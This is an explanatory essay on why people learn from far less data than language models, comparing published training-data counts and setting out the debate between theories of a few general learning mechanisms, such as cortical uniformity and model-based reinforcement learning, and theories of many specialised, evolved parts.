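# Human learning efficiency: a few simple mechanisms or many hard-to-formalise parts?

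## What sample efficiency means and how people and machines compare

Sample efficiency measures how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. If one student can solve quadratic equations after ten worked examples and another needs a hundred, the first is ten times as sample-efficient at that task. Artificial intelligence researchers apply the measure to both machines and people, and usually find that people are more sample-efficient. A child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the amount of language used to train a modern language model.

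Researchers disagree about how to explain this. Some think people owe their advantage to a few general learning mechanisms, which AI developers could copy or have partly copied already. Others attribute it to many specialised parts that accumulated through evolution and that no one has written down. Still others doubt that people have much of an advantage.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its weights, or parameters, are the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, has 1.6 trillion of them. The weights start out random, so the model's output is gibberish. In pretraining, the first and most general phase of training, the model is given text such as "the cat sat on the" and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The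 training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next a little more likely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, according to its developer's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

Developers then train the model on narrower material. DeepSeek used selected examples from fields such as mathematics and coding, followed by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards which actions to take. For a mathematics problem, the model writes several solutions, a scoring system rates them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

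In-context learning does not change the model's weights. If a user pastes in the manual for an unfamiliar piece of software, the model can use the software correctly for the rest of the conversation, but it won't have that knowledge in a new conversation without the manual.

The last term is the prior, which is whatever a learner assumes or knows before it sees the data. A small child who sees someone point at a zebra and say "zebra" may learn the word from that one example, because the child already sorts the world into animals, people and objects and only has to attach a name. A prior can come from evolution, earlier experience or a programmer.

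### Counting the words

Writers on the subject usually say a child has heard 100 million words by the age of 12 or 13. The number comes from the size limit in BabyLM, a contest running since 2023 in which researchers train language models on roughly as much language as a child hears. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million over twelve years. The organisers rounded this up to 100 million, which is about a fifth above the highest estimate.

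The yearly range comes from recordings of 329 English-speaking families in the Denver area. Between 2006 and 2009, their children, aged 2 to 48 months, wore a small recorder in a pocket for whole days, and software estimated the number of adult words spoken nearby, whether or not they were addressed to the child. After the first few months, the average was about 12,600 words in a twelve-hour day, or 4.6 million a year. The count excluded television and other children. The recordings stop at age four, so the figures for the other eight of the twelve years, when children go to school and start to read, are extrapolated.

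Children vary a great deal in how many words they hear. *Growing Up in a Digital World*, which used the same recording system with 84 two-year-olds, found a range of 4,228 to 34,418 adult words a day. Over twelve years, those rates would give about 19 million to 151 million words. This eightfold spread would matter in a study of child development, but it hardly affects the comparison with machines, where the gap is a factor in the hundreds of thousands.

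The usual estimate for adults comes from *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay by the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, and arrives at roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. Sixteen waking hours a day for eighteen years do give 210 million words at that rate. But this means 32,000 words a day, which is near the highest count the recorders picked up around any two-year-old.

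Only some AI developers publish their training data totals. *Motif 3* (2026), a developer's report, gives 12.5 trillion tokens. The largest published figure is 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video for Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026. Willison (2026) reports this figure in *Inkling* and complains that the accompanying data documentation contains almost nothing of interest.

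| Learner | Training data | Multiple of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Child to age 12 (BabyLM range) | 24–84 million words | 0.24–0.84 |
| Person to adulthood (Patel) | about 200 million tokens | 2 |
| Motif 3 | 12.5 trillion tokens | 125,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion tokens | 330,000 |
| Inkling | 45 trillion tokens, not all text | 450,000 |

Single-figure estimates of the ratio between a model's training data and a person's language exposure differ by a factor of a hundred. Patel says frontier models, the most capable of their time, train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and he calls the difference close to a million-fold. For a person exposed to 200 million tokens, a million-fold difference would require a corpus of 200 trillion, more than four times Inkling's. A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparison, and puts it at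 roughly four orders of magnitude between a 12-year-old and a frontier model. Yet the corpora it lists, from about 15 trillion tokens to the 40 trillion of Meta's Llama 4 Scout, are 150,000 to 400,000 times a child's 100 million tokens, or more than five orders of magnitude. On published figures, the ratio is about a few hundred thousand for a child and half that for an adult.

The units are also imprecise. English text averages roughly four tokens for every three words, but the ratio depends on the tokenizer, the software that splits up the text. Motif's tokenizer can combine several words into one token, and the developer estimates that its 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion under any of the other tokenizers it compared. Counts also differ in how they treat repetition. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) counts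 only unique data points, whereas word counts from a recorder in a child's pocket include every repeated "no". *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) explains that BabyLM's 2026 rules limit data and exposure separately. In the smaller English track, an entrant may use 10 million words of text but may run the model through 100 million words in total, so a second reading of the same article counts towards exposure but adds no data.

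Each of these corrections changes the ratio by a small factor at most. A more serious problem is that the ratio doesn't measure sample efficiency, which is the amount of data needed to reach *a given level of performance*. The table doesn't include performance. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, trained on about 300 billion tokens, 3,000 times the child's 100 million. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about 110 times as many as GPT-3. Developers added text because it was easy to obtain and the models kept improving, so the increase is poor evidence that learning algorithms became a hundred times worse in six years. The resulting models know far more law, chemistry and Portuguese than any 12-year-old.

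Choosing a common measure is also difficult. Language models are trained to predict the next token, and *How does the human brain compare to deep learning on sample efficiency* points out that they are already far better at this than people, who have never had any reason to practise it. BabyLM instead fixes the amount of training data at a child's level and compares how well different training methods use it.

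### Four quantities under one name

"Efficiency" in this debate can refer to any of four quantities. One, shown in the table, is the total data a learner takes in, counted from birth for a person or from random weights for a model.

Another is marginal learning, or how much training it takes to add one more skill or fact after a general education. Patel rests much of the argument on this. A trained programmer doesn't need a hundred professors to pick up another programming language, but Patel says each new skill for a pretrained model takes hundreds of human experts to write sample answers and marking schemes. During reinforcement learning, the model may then make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a single problem that a student would try once or twice. In apparent contrast, the LessWrong essay says that a frontier model will often use an unfamiliar notation correctly after seeing one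 example.

Both descriptions can be true, because Patel is talking about changes to the weights and the essay is talking about in-context learning. Which one to compare with human learning depends on whether the skill has to last. Someone who learns a notation on Monday usually still knows it on Friday, while a model that learned it in context keeps it only as long as the example stays in the input. But the model itself generates the thousands of attempts Patel describes, so they show that it uses a lot of practice and computation, not that it needs thousands of new examples from outside.

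Practice of that kind is measured separately, as the number of interactions with an environment, such as games played, miles driven or steps taken by a robot. The fourth quantity is the computation spent on each example or interaction. More computation per interaction can make up for fewer interactions, and vice versa. The game-playing program EfficientZero V2, for example, learns a model of how a game responds to its moves, uses that model to search possible continuations before it acts, and goes back over old experience to learn more from it. On a standard test with 26 Atari video games, it gets 100,000 steps per game, about two hours of play. According to the LessWrong essay, its average score is 2.43 times the human baseline and its median score is 1.29 times the baseline.

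The program gets only two hours of practice on each game and starts with no prior knowledge, while the human players have a lifetime of experience. It is therefore efficient in its use of interactions and extremely efficient in its use of total data. It is inefficient in its use of computation, because each step of real play requires a great deal of internal processing. Its results also vary between games. It beats the human score in 15 of the 26, but in *Private Eye*, a detective game in which rewards are rare, it scores about 100 against a human score of 70,000.

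People disagree about whether computation should count against a learner. Steven Byrnes, an AI-safety researcher who works on theories of the brain, raised the case of AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which trained on 40 million games against itself. If 100 real games would have been enough to learn the rules, and the program could have played the rest "in its head", Byrnes would find that interesting but would still want to know about the 40 million. An engineer with little data and plenty of hardware can ignore them. But Byrnes's position seems better for explaining how people learn, because a person doesn't have time to play 40 million games in their head either.

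### Few or many, and three questions behind that one

The first answer is that a few general-purpose mechanisms, each simple enough to describe in full, account for most of human learning efficiency, and experience and sheer size account for the rest. The second is that the efficiency comes from many specialised parts working together, such as particular drives, built-in expectations and learning rules suited to one job. On this view, natural selection added these parts over a very long time, and no one can currently specify them well enough to build them.

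Each answer combines claims about how many parts there are, whether anyone can write them down, and whether anyone can reproduce them. It is easy to find cases where one of these claims is true and another is false.

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical recipe for ideal prediction. It considers every computer program that could have generated the data so far, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and predicts accordingly. This single mechanism has an exact definition that fits on a page, and it learns from very little data, but it can't be run because it requires infinite computation. A jet airliner, by contrast, can be built despite having a vast number of parts, and there is a drawing for each one. No grammar book completely captures fluent English, but pretraining reproduces it from examples. The camp that favours many hard-to-formalise parts therefore can't conclude that nobody can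 build something just because nobody can formalise it. However, the example gives its opponents only limited support, because pretraining took trillions of tokens to produce fluent English, and the need for that much data is what is in dispute.

The same separation clarifies who disagrees with whom. Byrnes guesses that human-level AI will need only "one consumer gaming GPU", a single graphics processor of the kind sold for video games, even for training from scratch. The LessWrong essay allows that the training code might run to a few hundred lines, but puts the necessary computation at least a thousand times beyond the best such processor. Both expect the program to be short, but they disagree about how much computation it needs. Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees with Byrnes that current methods lack something fundamental and concludes that human-level AI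 is nowhere near, because nobody knows what the missing thing is. That is a fair point about current knowledge, but it doesn't bear on whether the missing thing will turn out to be one part or five hundred.

All this assumes that people's advantage is large enough to need explaining, which the third view denies. According to the LessWrong essay, the most startling ratios compare a person who has years of experience with a network that starts from random weights (the standard example is the teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours), or a child who sees, hears and touches things with a model that gets only text. In an MIT master's thesis, *On sample efficiency in artificial and biological agents*, Prinster (2019) tried to measure the difference more fairly. He designed a set of tasks that each draw on a different aspect of general intelligence, and put people and programs through an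 initial stage of learning before comparing them, so that people's prior knowledge would not decide the outcome.

Fair comparison shrinks the gap but may not come close to eliminating it. The essay itself lists other causes, including a form of reinforcement learning that the brain probably uses and that developers have not yet applied to language models at scale. This is the kind of mechanism the first camp has in mind. In a reply, Byrnes imagined a general-purpose learning program that gets the equivalent of eighteen years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, followed by thirty hours driving a real car. Byrnes argued that no existing algorithm could then drive like a person, even though this comparison holds the data fixed. The essayist replied that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 might manage it with about two years of varied real driving, and put the chance at perhaps 60%,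 but granted that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing for a machine to learn to drive the way a person does.

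## The case that a few mechanisms are enough

People who explain human learning by a few mechanisms disagree about whether AI developers already have them. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that the most important one is an algorithm nobody has discovered yet. Samuel Knoche, who wrote the LessWrong essay discussed above, *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, thinks developers know most of the ingredients but still have to combine them at scale.

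### A uniform cortex

The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, which people use to see, speak, plan and reason. It has about six layers of cells, arranged in a pattern that looks broadly similar throughout. In the 1950s the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle found that neurons in the cortex connect much more densely up and down through the layers than sideways, forming narrow columns. *Vernon Mountcastle's Big Idea* describes his later proposal that every column runs the same algorithm, whether it handles vision, language or movement. Under this hypothesis, called cortical uniformity, one patch of cortex learns to see because it gets signals from the eyes, and another learns to move the hand because its output goes to the hand's muscles.

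The hypothesis is relevant to learning efficiency because people learn quickly in fields that evolution can't have prepared them for. Byrnes points out that people invented farming, computers and rockets with a single brain design, which has changed little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Nobody is born with a mechanism specific to programming, so whatever lets a student pick up a programming language must be more general. A general ability could still have many parts, so the case for a few mechanisms also depends on the brain's anatomy.

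Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, applied the idea to the whole brain in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015). He thinks people are born with only the learning machinery, a reward system, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits, and learn everything else. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby instead describe the mind as a collection of inborn mechanisms, each suited to a particular problem. In Cannell's account, infants start with basic taste detectors and simple likes and dislikes. Feedback from digestion and mood then revises these, and many adults come to enjoy bitter things like coffee and beer.

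If every patch of cortex is a general-purpose module, something has to control which modules work together. Reading aloud, for example, requires information to pass from areas that process sight to areas that control speech. Cannell attributes this control to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. In a simplified version, N modules have N² possible connections between them, and the basal ganglia can open or close each one. A fully connected control network would then need N⁴ connections of its own. That is 100 million for 100 modules, which is feasible, but a trillion for 1,000, so the real wiring is probably sparse. Something must then determine which connections exist, and if evolution selected them individually, the design is less simple than it looks.

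### What the rewiring experiments show

The best-known evidence for uniformity comes from ferrets. In 2000 Sharma and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had rerouted visual signals from ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex. Cells there began to respond to edges at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the animals could use this tissue to see, although not as well as with normal visual cortex.

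This is strong evidence against the idea that the auditory cortex contains fixed circuits that can only process sound. It is weaker evidence that both areas run the same algorithm. Cannell notes that many different learning algorithms develop edge detectors when trained on images, and takes this as support for general-purpose learning. But for the same reason, finding edge detectors in the auditory cortex doesn't show which algorithm produced them. The poorer vision could be due to the crude surgery, as Cannell suggests, or to each area having built-in adjustments for its usual job.

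Some blind people find their way by making clicks and listening to the echoes. When Thaler and colleagues scanned the brains of such people in 2011, they found that areas that normally process vision did much of the processing. The visual cortex can therefore do something useful without input from the eyes. But locating objects by echo resembles seeing them, so the result would fit equally well if the area were specialised for space rather than sight. People have also learned to interpret signals delivered as touch on the tongue, and a device based on this gives blind people a primitive form of vision. This shows how readily the brain can use a new source of information, but not which tissue does the learning.

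Against this view, every human brain has much the same areas in much the same places, and damage to one of them can leave a person unable to recognise faces while most other abilities survive. Cannell answers that the layout follows from where signals enter the cortex. On this account, the primary visual cortex handles vision because signals from the eyes arrive there, and an injury destroys whatever the tissue had learned. This explanation works less well for people born with a malformed area. If the cortex were uniform, a neighbouring area should take over completely, but it often doesn't.

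Byrnes (2020), in *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity*, accepts that regions differ in two ways. Some have more of particular types of neuron, which Byrnes compares to hyperparameters, the settings a programmer chooses before training a network. The genome also almost certainly specifies a rough wiring diagram of how regions connect. Byrnes didn't know whether this diagram contains tens of connections or millions, but guessed that it contributes little to human intelligence. That guess matters because millions of purposeful connections would be the kind of accumulated detail that the other camp believes in.

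The post replied to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In *Science* in 2014, Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean had argued against the idea of a single cortical circuit. They wrote that nearly forty years after the idea first appeared, there was still no consensus that such a circuit existed, and little evidence that a uniform design could account for everything the cortex does, even in simple mammals. They listed ten computations that seemed to need different machinery, including working memory, decision-making and variable binding. Variable binding means attaching a particular value to a placeholder, as when a listener takes "you" to be the subject of "You jump".

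Byrnes tried to explain all ten with one algorithm, which builds small predictive models and combines them. A model for "you" predicts a noun, a model for "jump" predicts a verb, and a third predicts that a noun followed by a verb will form a sentence, so the three combine as "You jump". For working memory, Byrnes suggested that active models fade gradually instead of switching off. Byrnes assigned decision-making largely to the basal ganglia, which keeps the cortex uniform by moving the work elsewhere. These are sketches of how one algorithm might do each job, and Byrnes had no program that did these jobs. Byrnes later added a warning that the post contains mistakes and dates from early in a self-taught education in neuroscience.

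### An undiscovered algorithm and a gaming computer

Byrnes believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models lack it. The cortex contains about 100 million repeating units, and neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what their layers do. Anyone with a correct and complete theory could write a simulation that sees, talks and does science as people do, but the existing simulations are toy models. Byrnes concludes that a learning algorithm with these abilities exists and that nobody has found it.

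This argument supports the claim that something is missing better than the claim that the missing thing is simple. A programmer can describe how a language model learns in a few pages, while the brain looks far messier, so the brain seems an odd example of a simpler design. Byrnes answers that good ideas often look simple only in hindsight. Researchers were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others worked out an elegant framework. He adds that the genome is too small to hold a very complicated design.

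Byrnes considers the possibility that progress depends on 10,000 separate missing pieces, but only in a footnote. Elsewhere, Byrnes predicts that once researchers understand the brain's broad principle, they will be able to take any other tricks they need from the roughly 100,000 existing neuroscience papers. Byrnes estimates that getting from the first impressive results to superhuman AI would take perhaps 30 person-years of work at most. In effect, Byrnes accepts that the brain may have many parts but denies that they would be hard to reproduce.

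The guess about one gaming GPU is based on two estimates in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, also by Byrnes. For the brain's processing, Byrnes starts with the estimate in an earlier report by Joe Carlsmith and lowers it. For memory, Byrnes argues that everything the brain has learned would fit into at most about 100 billion bits, or one bit for every thousand of its roughly 100 trillion synapses. That is 12.5 gigabytes, which a good gaming card can hold. If each synapse needed a byte, as a language model's parameter often does, the total would be 8,000 times as large.

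Training on a single card might still take many months, so Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre chips and finish in perhaps a couple of weeks. Nobody can check these figures without the algorithm. They also don't follow from cortical uniformity, because a uniform cortex could run one simple algorithm that needs a warehouse full of chips.

As an example of what the missing algorithm can do, Byrnes cites deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language and invented one. A language model trained on text without any grammar wouldn't start producing grammatical sentences. But linguists have often cited the same children as evidence for an inborn language faculty, which would support the view that human learning depends on many hard-to-formalise parts.

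Byrnes also argued in 2025 that language models get their power almost entirely from imitating human text, and so naturally can't get past what people already know. AI systems have since proved mathematical results that no person had proved before, so they evidently can, at least in mathematics. But we can't tell from a proof how much data the system needed to become good at mathematics, so Byrnes could still be right about efficiency.

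### Known ingredients, not yet combined

Knoche also thinks the core of intelligence may be simple, but doubts that developers are missing the main part of it. Knoche attributes much of the human advantage to the unfair comparisons described earlier. People also inherit useful drives, such as curiosity, and have very large brains, which matters because larger networks generally need less data to reach a given level of performance.

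Other factors concern how developers train their models. The most important is model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a world model (a predictor of what will happen next) and then practises inside it. Dreamer 4 (Hafner and colleagues, 2025) learned to find diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* from 2,500 hours of recorded play. During training it never played the real game, only versions generated by its world model. It learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions even when only 100 hours of the recordings included the players' key presses and mouse movements. Nobody has yet built a world model broad enough to train a language model this way on all the subjects it deals with.

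Knoche also describes ways to learn more from a limited amount of text. Training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on the same amount of new text. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a network on moving grid patterns, each generated by a hidden rule that the network had to work out to predict what came next. After 160 million tokens of these patterns, it learned from ordinary material about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a network without this preparation. Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write one document based on another with similar content, then used it to produce more training text. On question-answering tests, this gave up to about 60% of the improvement that came from having twenty times as much original text.

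These gains are useful but small next to the gap. Even if they multiplied, and the last one counted as a full factor of twenty, they would reduce the need for data by a factor of about 130. A language model trains on a few hundred thousand times as much data as a child gets. Most of the explanation must then come from earlier experience, world models and brain size, and Knoche doesn't estimate how much each contributes.

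*Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* proposes a different combination of familiar methods. A developer would train a network with far more parameters than its task seems to need, using a very high learning rate, so that the weights change a lot at each step. The network should perform poorly until near the end of training and fail to memorise much of its data, but eventually reach a solution that generalises widely. The idea came from an article about childhood amnesia, adults' inability to remember their earliest years. If it works, matching human sample efficiency would require only an unusual use of the present algorithm.

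Byrnes and Knoche reach different conclusions, but both think that people rely on some form of model-based reinforcement learning and that language models don't yet use it properly. Knoche sees an early version of the mechanism in programs such as Dreamer and EfficientZero. On this view, the remaining work is mostly to extend it beyond games and combine it with the other ingredients. Byrnes expects an algorithm so different that today's relationship between computation and performance won't apply, partly because the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a language model.

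That difference in appearance may not mean much. The brain has to learn with slow, noisy cells that have only local information, and some of its strange circuitry may exist to cope with those limits. Knoche notes that the learning rules biologists consider realistic often need extra steps or helper networks, and that so far they haven't beaten the standard method on ordinary chips.

The two positions make different predictions about data and computation. Knoche expects most further reductions in data to require more computation per example, since imagining and replaying experience both take processing. Byrnes expects a single discovery to greatly reduce both data and computation. The grid-pattern experiment did reduce both, but by a factor of less than two.

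### Observing, acting and switching between them

*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) starts from the way children learn. A toddler with a new toy may try things at random, watch another child, or follow a parent's instructions, and moves easily between these. In AI, each kind of learning has its own methods, and engineers decide when to use each. Dupoux and colleagues propose a three-component system that would make these decisions itself.

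System A learns by observation. It takes a piece of experience, sets part of it aside as a target, and learns to predict that part from the rest. A task generator G turns a sample x into an input and a target, (x_in, x_tar) = G(x). Training adjusts the parameters θ to minimise the average error between the prediction f_θ(x_in) and x_tar. Pretraining a language model works like this, with the next token as the target. Infants also learn a lot by observation. Newborns can distinguish speech sounds from many languages, but between 6 and 12 months they get better at distinguishing the sounds of their own language and worse with others. But a system that only observes can't choose what to look at and has trouble telling causes from correlations.

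System B learns by acting. It looks for a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected total reward:

J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is the action, and r is the reward. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Babies learn to walk in roughly this way. They roll, crawl and wobble until they can manage a few steps, rather than beginning by copying adults. Such learning can find solutions that nobody has demonstrated, but it usually takes very many attempts.

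Dupoux and colleagues think each system can make up for much of what the other lacks. A realistic robot can move in 200 to 300 independent ways, far too many for blind trial and error. System A can make the problem smaller by summarising what the cameras see and grouping small movements into skills. It can also predict the results of an action before the robot tries it, and its prediction errors can serve as a reward for exploring. In an Atari experiment, a program called CURL, which learned compact summaries of the screen, did as well as one given hand-written descriptions of the game. System B in turn finds better data for System A, as a child does by turning towards a puzzling sound or dropping a toy to see what happens.

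System M, the controller, receives a few summary signals, such as uncertainty, prediction error, pain or the sight of a face looking straight at the learner. It then opens or closes the connections between A, B and a store of remembered episodes. High uncertainty might lead to exploration, for instance. During sleep, the controller would disconnect the senses and muscles and let A and B learn from stored episodes.

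Dupoux and colleagues suggest that evolution has fixed System M's rules, so that only Systems A and B learn during a lifetime. This seems hard to reconcile with school, where people acquire new ways of learning. They answer that a fixed rule can support flexible learning. If System M always gives priority to what a trusted person points out, a child can learn about almost anything from a teacher.

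To find those rules, Dupoux and colleagues would imitate evolution. A set of numbers φ, which serves as a genome, determines the starting state of all three systems. A and B then learn over the agent's simulated lifetime. At the end, an outer program scores that lifetime with a fitness function and adjusts φ for the next one. Engineers would write only the fitness function and the simulated environments. But each lifetime provides only one data point, and the outer program might need millions. Dupoux and colleagues think fully autonomous systems with a broad range of abilities are probably decades away.

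A design with three systems may be less simple than it sounds, because System M could contain a long list of inborn triggers. The paper's examples include faces, direct gaze, dominance displays, approaching objects and heights. Dupoux and colleagues reply that most such signals are easy to compute. For instance, a newborn's preference for faces amounts to a preference for a dark T shape on a white background. Their design resembles Byrnes's division between a general learner and an inborn steering subsystem that supplies its drives. But Byrnes thinks the cortex starts out essentially random, while Dupoux and colleagues hold that no animal begins life with a random network. Their design therefore needs an evolutionary search, or something equally good, to find the starting state.

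### An old theory of learning returns

Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, defends a single learning mechanism on philosophical grounds. Associationism is the theory that people and animals learn by forming and adjusting associations from experience, as Pavlov's dogs learned to expect food at the sound of a bell. It lost support in the second half of the twentieth century, when critics argued that such a mechanism was too weak to explain human thought. As late as 2002, the philosopher Peter Carruthers held that there were principled reasons why most neural networks that learn this way could never explain structured thinking or learning from one example.

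Rothschild thinks deep learning has largely destroyed that objection with one basic method, supervised learning. A network corrects its guesses against known answers, as a language model does with the next token in pretraining. Researchers have found ways to supply such answers in areas that don't seem to have any. To train an image generator, developers add random noise to a picture and have the network predict the noise. The trained network can then make a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. A chess program gets feedback only when it wins or loses, so it learns to predict how promising each position is and uses its later predictions to correct the earlier ones.

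Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects that supervised learning doesn't happen in nature, because animals such as squirrels learn without schooling. Rothschild agrees that animals don't receive labelled examples, but thinks their brains may construct something similar. When an animal makes a prediction, what happens next can serve as the correct answer. Dopamine signals in mammals track the difference between expected and actual reward, much as a chess program does.

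Rothschild sets out several limits to the argument. A network trained by gradual correction may come to reason in ways that look nothing like association. Its success also depends on its structure. Image-recognition networks, for example, became practical once designers made them process every small area of a picture in the same way. The argument also holds only if AI is a useful model of human learning, and AI systems train on far more data than any person encounters. It therefore supports the claim that one mechanism can reach human abilities with enough data, but not that it can do so with the amount of data a child gets.

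People could also learn by a single rule and still be born with expectations about number, space or other people's intentions. Celia Heyes and colleagues suggested in 2020 that evolution had mainly specialised perception, attention, motivation and movement, and had left the central learning mechanisms general. If they are right, the learning rule could be simple, with much of its efficiency coming from these specialisations.

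## The case that many parts are needed

The opposing camp thinks that human learning efficiency comes mostly from a great many specialised parts. An early version of this view appears in *The Society of Mind* (1986), where the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described the mind as a large collection of simple processes, or agents, none of which is intelligent by itself. When a child builds a tower of blocks, one agent starts the tower, another adds blocks, and another determines when to stop. The agent that adds blocks depends on others that find a block, pick it up and put it in place. Minsky thought intelligence came from the variety of the agents and the ways they control one another, rather than from any single principle.

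Minsky expected children to develop many of these agents as they grow up, so a few mechanisms for making new agents could produce a mind with a huge number of parts.

In *Kluge* (2008), Gary Marcus, the critic of cortical uniformity, gave an evolutionary reason to expect a messier design. A kluge is a clumsy, improvised solution that works well enough. Natural selection can only modify what an animal already has, and every intermediate version has to survive, so new systems are built on top of old ones. Marcus compared the mind to a power station that its operators could never shut down, so its computers controlled vacuum tubes, which controlled even older machinery that ran on compressed gas.

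If Marcus is right, the mind will be hard to describe, but the parts that make it so may not help people learn from little data. One of his main examples is human memory. A computer can look things up at a fixed address, but people find them by association, so similar events blur together. Marcus treats this blurring as a defect, and an engineer who wanted a fast learner might prefer to leave it out.

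### Five ingredients of fast learning

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, tried to identify parts that do save data. They illustrated their list with *Frostbite*, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. After 924 hours of play, DQN, a DeepMind program that learned from the screen and the score, scored less than a tenth as much as a professional gamer who had practised for about two hours. After 231 hours, an improved version still scored less than half as much as the gamer. Two members of Lake's team watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched the gamer's score within 20 minutes of practice.

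People can also change their goals. A competent player could aim for the lowest possible score, or beat a friend by only a few points to avoid embarrassing them, with little or no further practice, whereas DQN would have to train again.

The first ingredient is intuitive physics, the expectations people have about objects. By two months old, infants expect objects to keep existing, to move along continuous paths and not to pass through each other. According to one theory, people run rough mental simulations, like the physics software in a video game. Such a simulation can predict whether a tower of blocks will fall and answer new questions, such as what would happen if some of the blocks were lead. A network called PhysNet learned to predict whether towers of two to four blocks would fall, and did as well as people on photographs of real towers. But it needed 100,000 to 200,000 training scenes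 to learn that single judgement.

Intuitive psychology lets people interpret behaviour in terms of goals and beliefs. If one figure moves towards a box and another blocks its way, even infants tend to see the second as hindering the first. A simple rule could produce this reaction. But if the box contains something dangerous, the second figure is helping, and if the first figure knows about the danger and wants the box anyway, the interpretation changes again. Lake and colleagues think a learner would do better to model how others choose their actions than to keep adding rules. In *Frostbite*, a beginner who watches an expert avoid the birds can infer that they are dangerous without touching one.

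A causal model represents how something came about. Someone who sees an unfamiliar letter can work out roughly which pen strokes produced it, and can then recognise the letter in other people's handwriting. A system that only compares patterns of pixels needs many examples to learn which differences matter.

Compositionality means building new ideas out of familiar parts. A person who sees an unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle can think of it as wheels, a platform, a post and handlebars, so they only have to learn how the parts fit together.

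In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Sina Tafazoli, Timothy Buschman and colleagues reported something similar in monkeys' brains. They trained monkeys on three related tasks. The animals judged the shape of an image in one task and its colour in the other two. They answered by looking in one of two directions, and one of the colour tasks used the same pair of directions as the shape task. Recordings from their neurons showed that both colour tasks used the same patterns of activity to represent colour, and that tasks requiring the same eye movements shared patterns for those movements. The brain combined these components as each task required.

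This supports Lake and colleagues on compositionality, but only weakly supports the wider case that many parts are inherited. Monkeys aren't born knowing these laboratory tasks, so they must have learned at least some of the components. Artificial networks trained on several tasks also reuse components between them, so a general learning algorithm might produce compositionality without any special mechanism for it. The monkeys had practised all three tasks, so the recordings also don't show how much faster they would have learned a fourth.

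The last ingredient is learning to learn, in which practice on earlier tasks speeds up later ones. After practising 13 Atari games, a program called Actor-Mimic could take one or two million frames to reach scores that might otherwise have taken four or five million. People can reach the same scores in a few minutes. Lake and colleagues suspect that experience helps people more because they store it as causes and reusable parts.

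The program Bayesian Program Learning combines causal models, compositionality and learning to learn. It represents a handwritten character as a sequence of strokes. After training on about 150 characters from five alphabets, it could recognise a new character from one example as well as people. With the same training, a standard image-recognition network made errors 23% of the time, compared with 4% for people. With six times as much training, the network still made two to three times as many errors as people.

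This is good evidence that the right parts can save a lot of data. But the researchers wrote some of the program's knowledge of handwriting by hand, and the program works only on handwriting. Its success also counts against the more pessimistic members of this camp, since people managed to write these parts down. It is also unclear whether a fast learner needs all five. EfficientZero V2 learns most Atari games quickly without any built-in knowledge of objects or other minds.

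### Ideas that evolution found

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with the AI-safety researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that AI lacks parts of a more abstract kind. He starts from the premise that a very capable mind needs many algorithmic ideas. His earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, gives search, probability distributions and gradient descent (the standard way to adjust a network's weights) as examples. He doesn't expect a computer to become intelligent until someone has had the necessary ideas, just as steel doesn't turn into a bridge by itself.

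Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" seems to contradict the view that many parts are needed. Sutton observed that general methods that can use more computation have repeatedly beaten programs full of human knowledge. Benson-Tilsen accepts this, but points out that someone still had to invent those methods. The parts he has in mind are more like a new way of learning from feedback than a built-in fact about falling blocks.

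He doesn't say how many ideas are missing. In the debate he writes both "a bunch" and "several", and in the earlier essay he admits he has almost no idea how much more understanding AI requires. If three or four are missing, he and Byrnes are describing much the same situation.

His next premise is that evolution found these ideas through a very rich search. It varied many features of the brain over a very long time, and the feedback came from how well whole animals survived and reproduced. Natural selection can favour a mutation that slightly changes how a brain learns, even if the benefit appears only after 20 years. AI developers get most of their feedback from short tasks and small training runs, so they are much less likely to notice such an improvement. Benson-Tilsen still expects people to find these ideas about a million times faster than evolution did. In the meantime, he expects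 AI to be strong on short tasks with clear scores and weak on much else.

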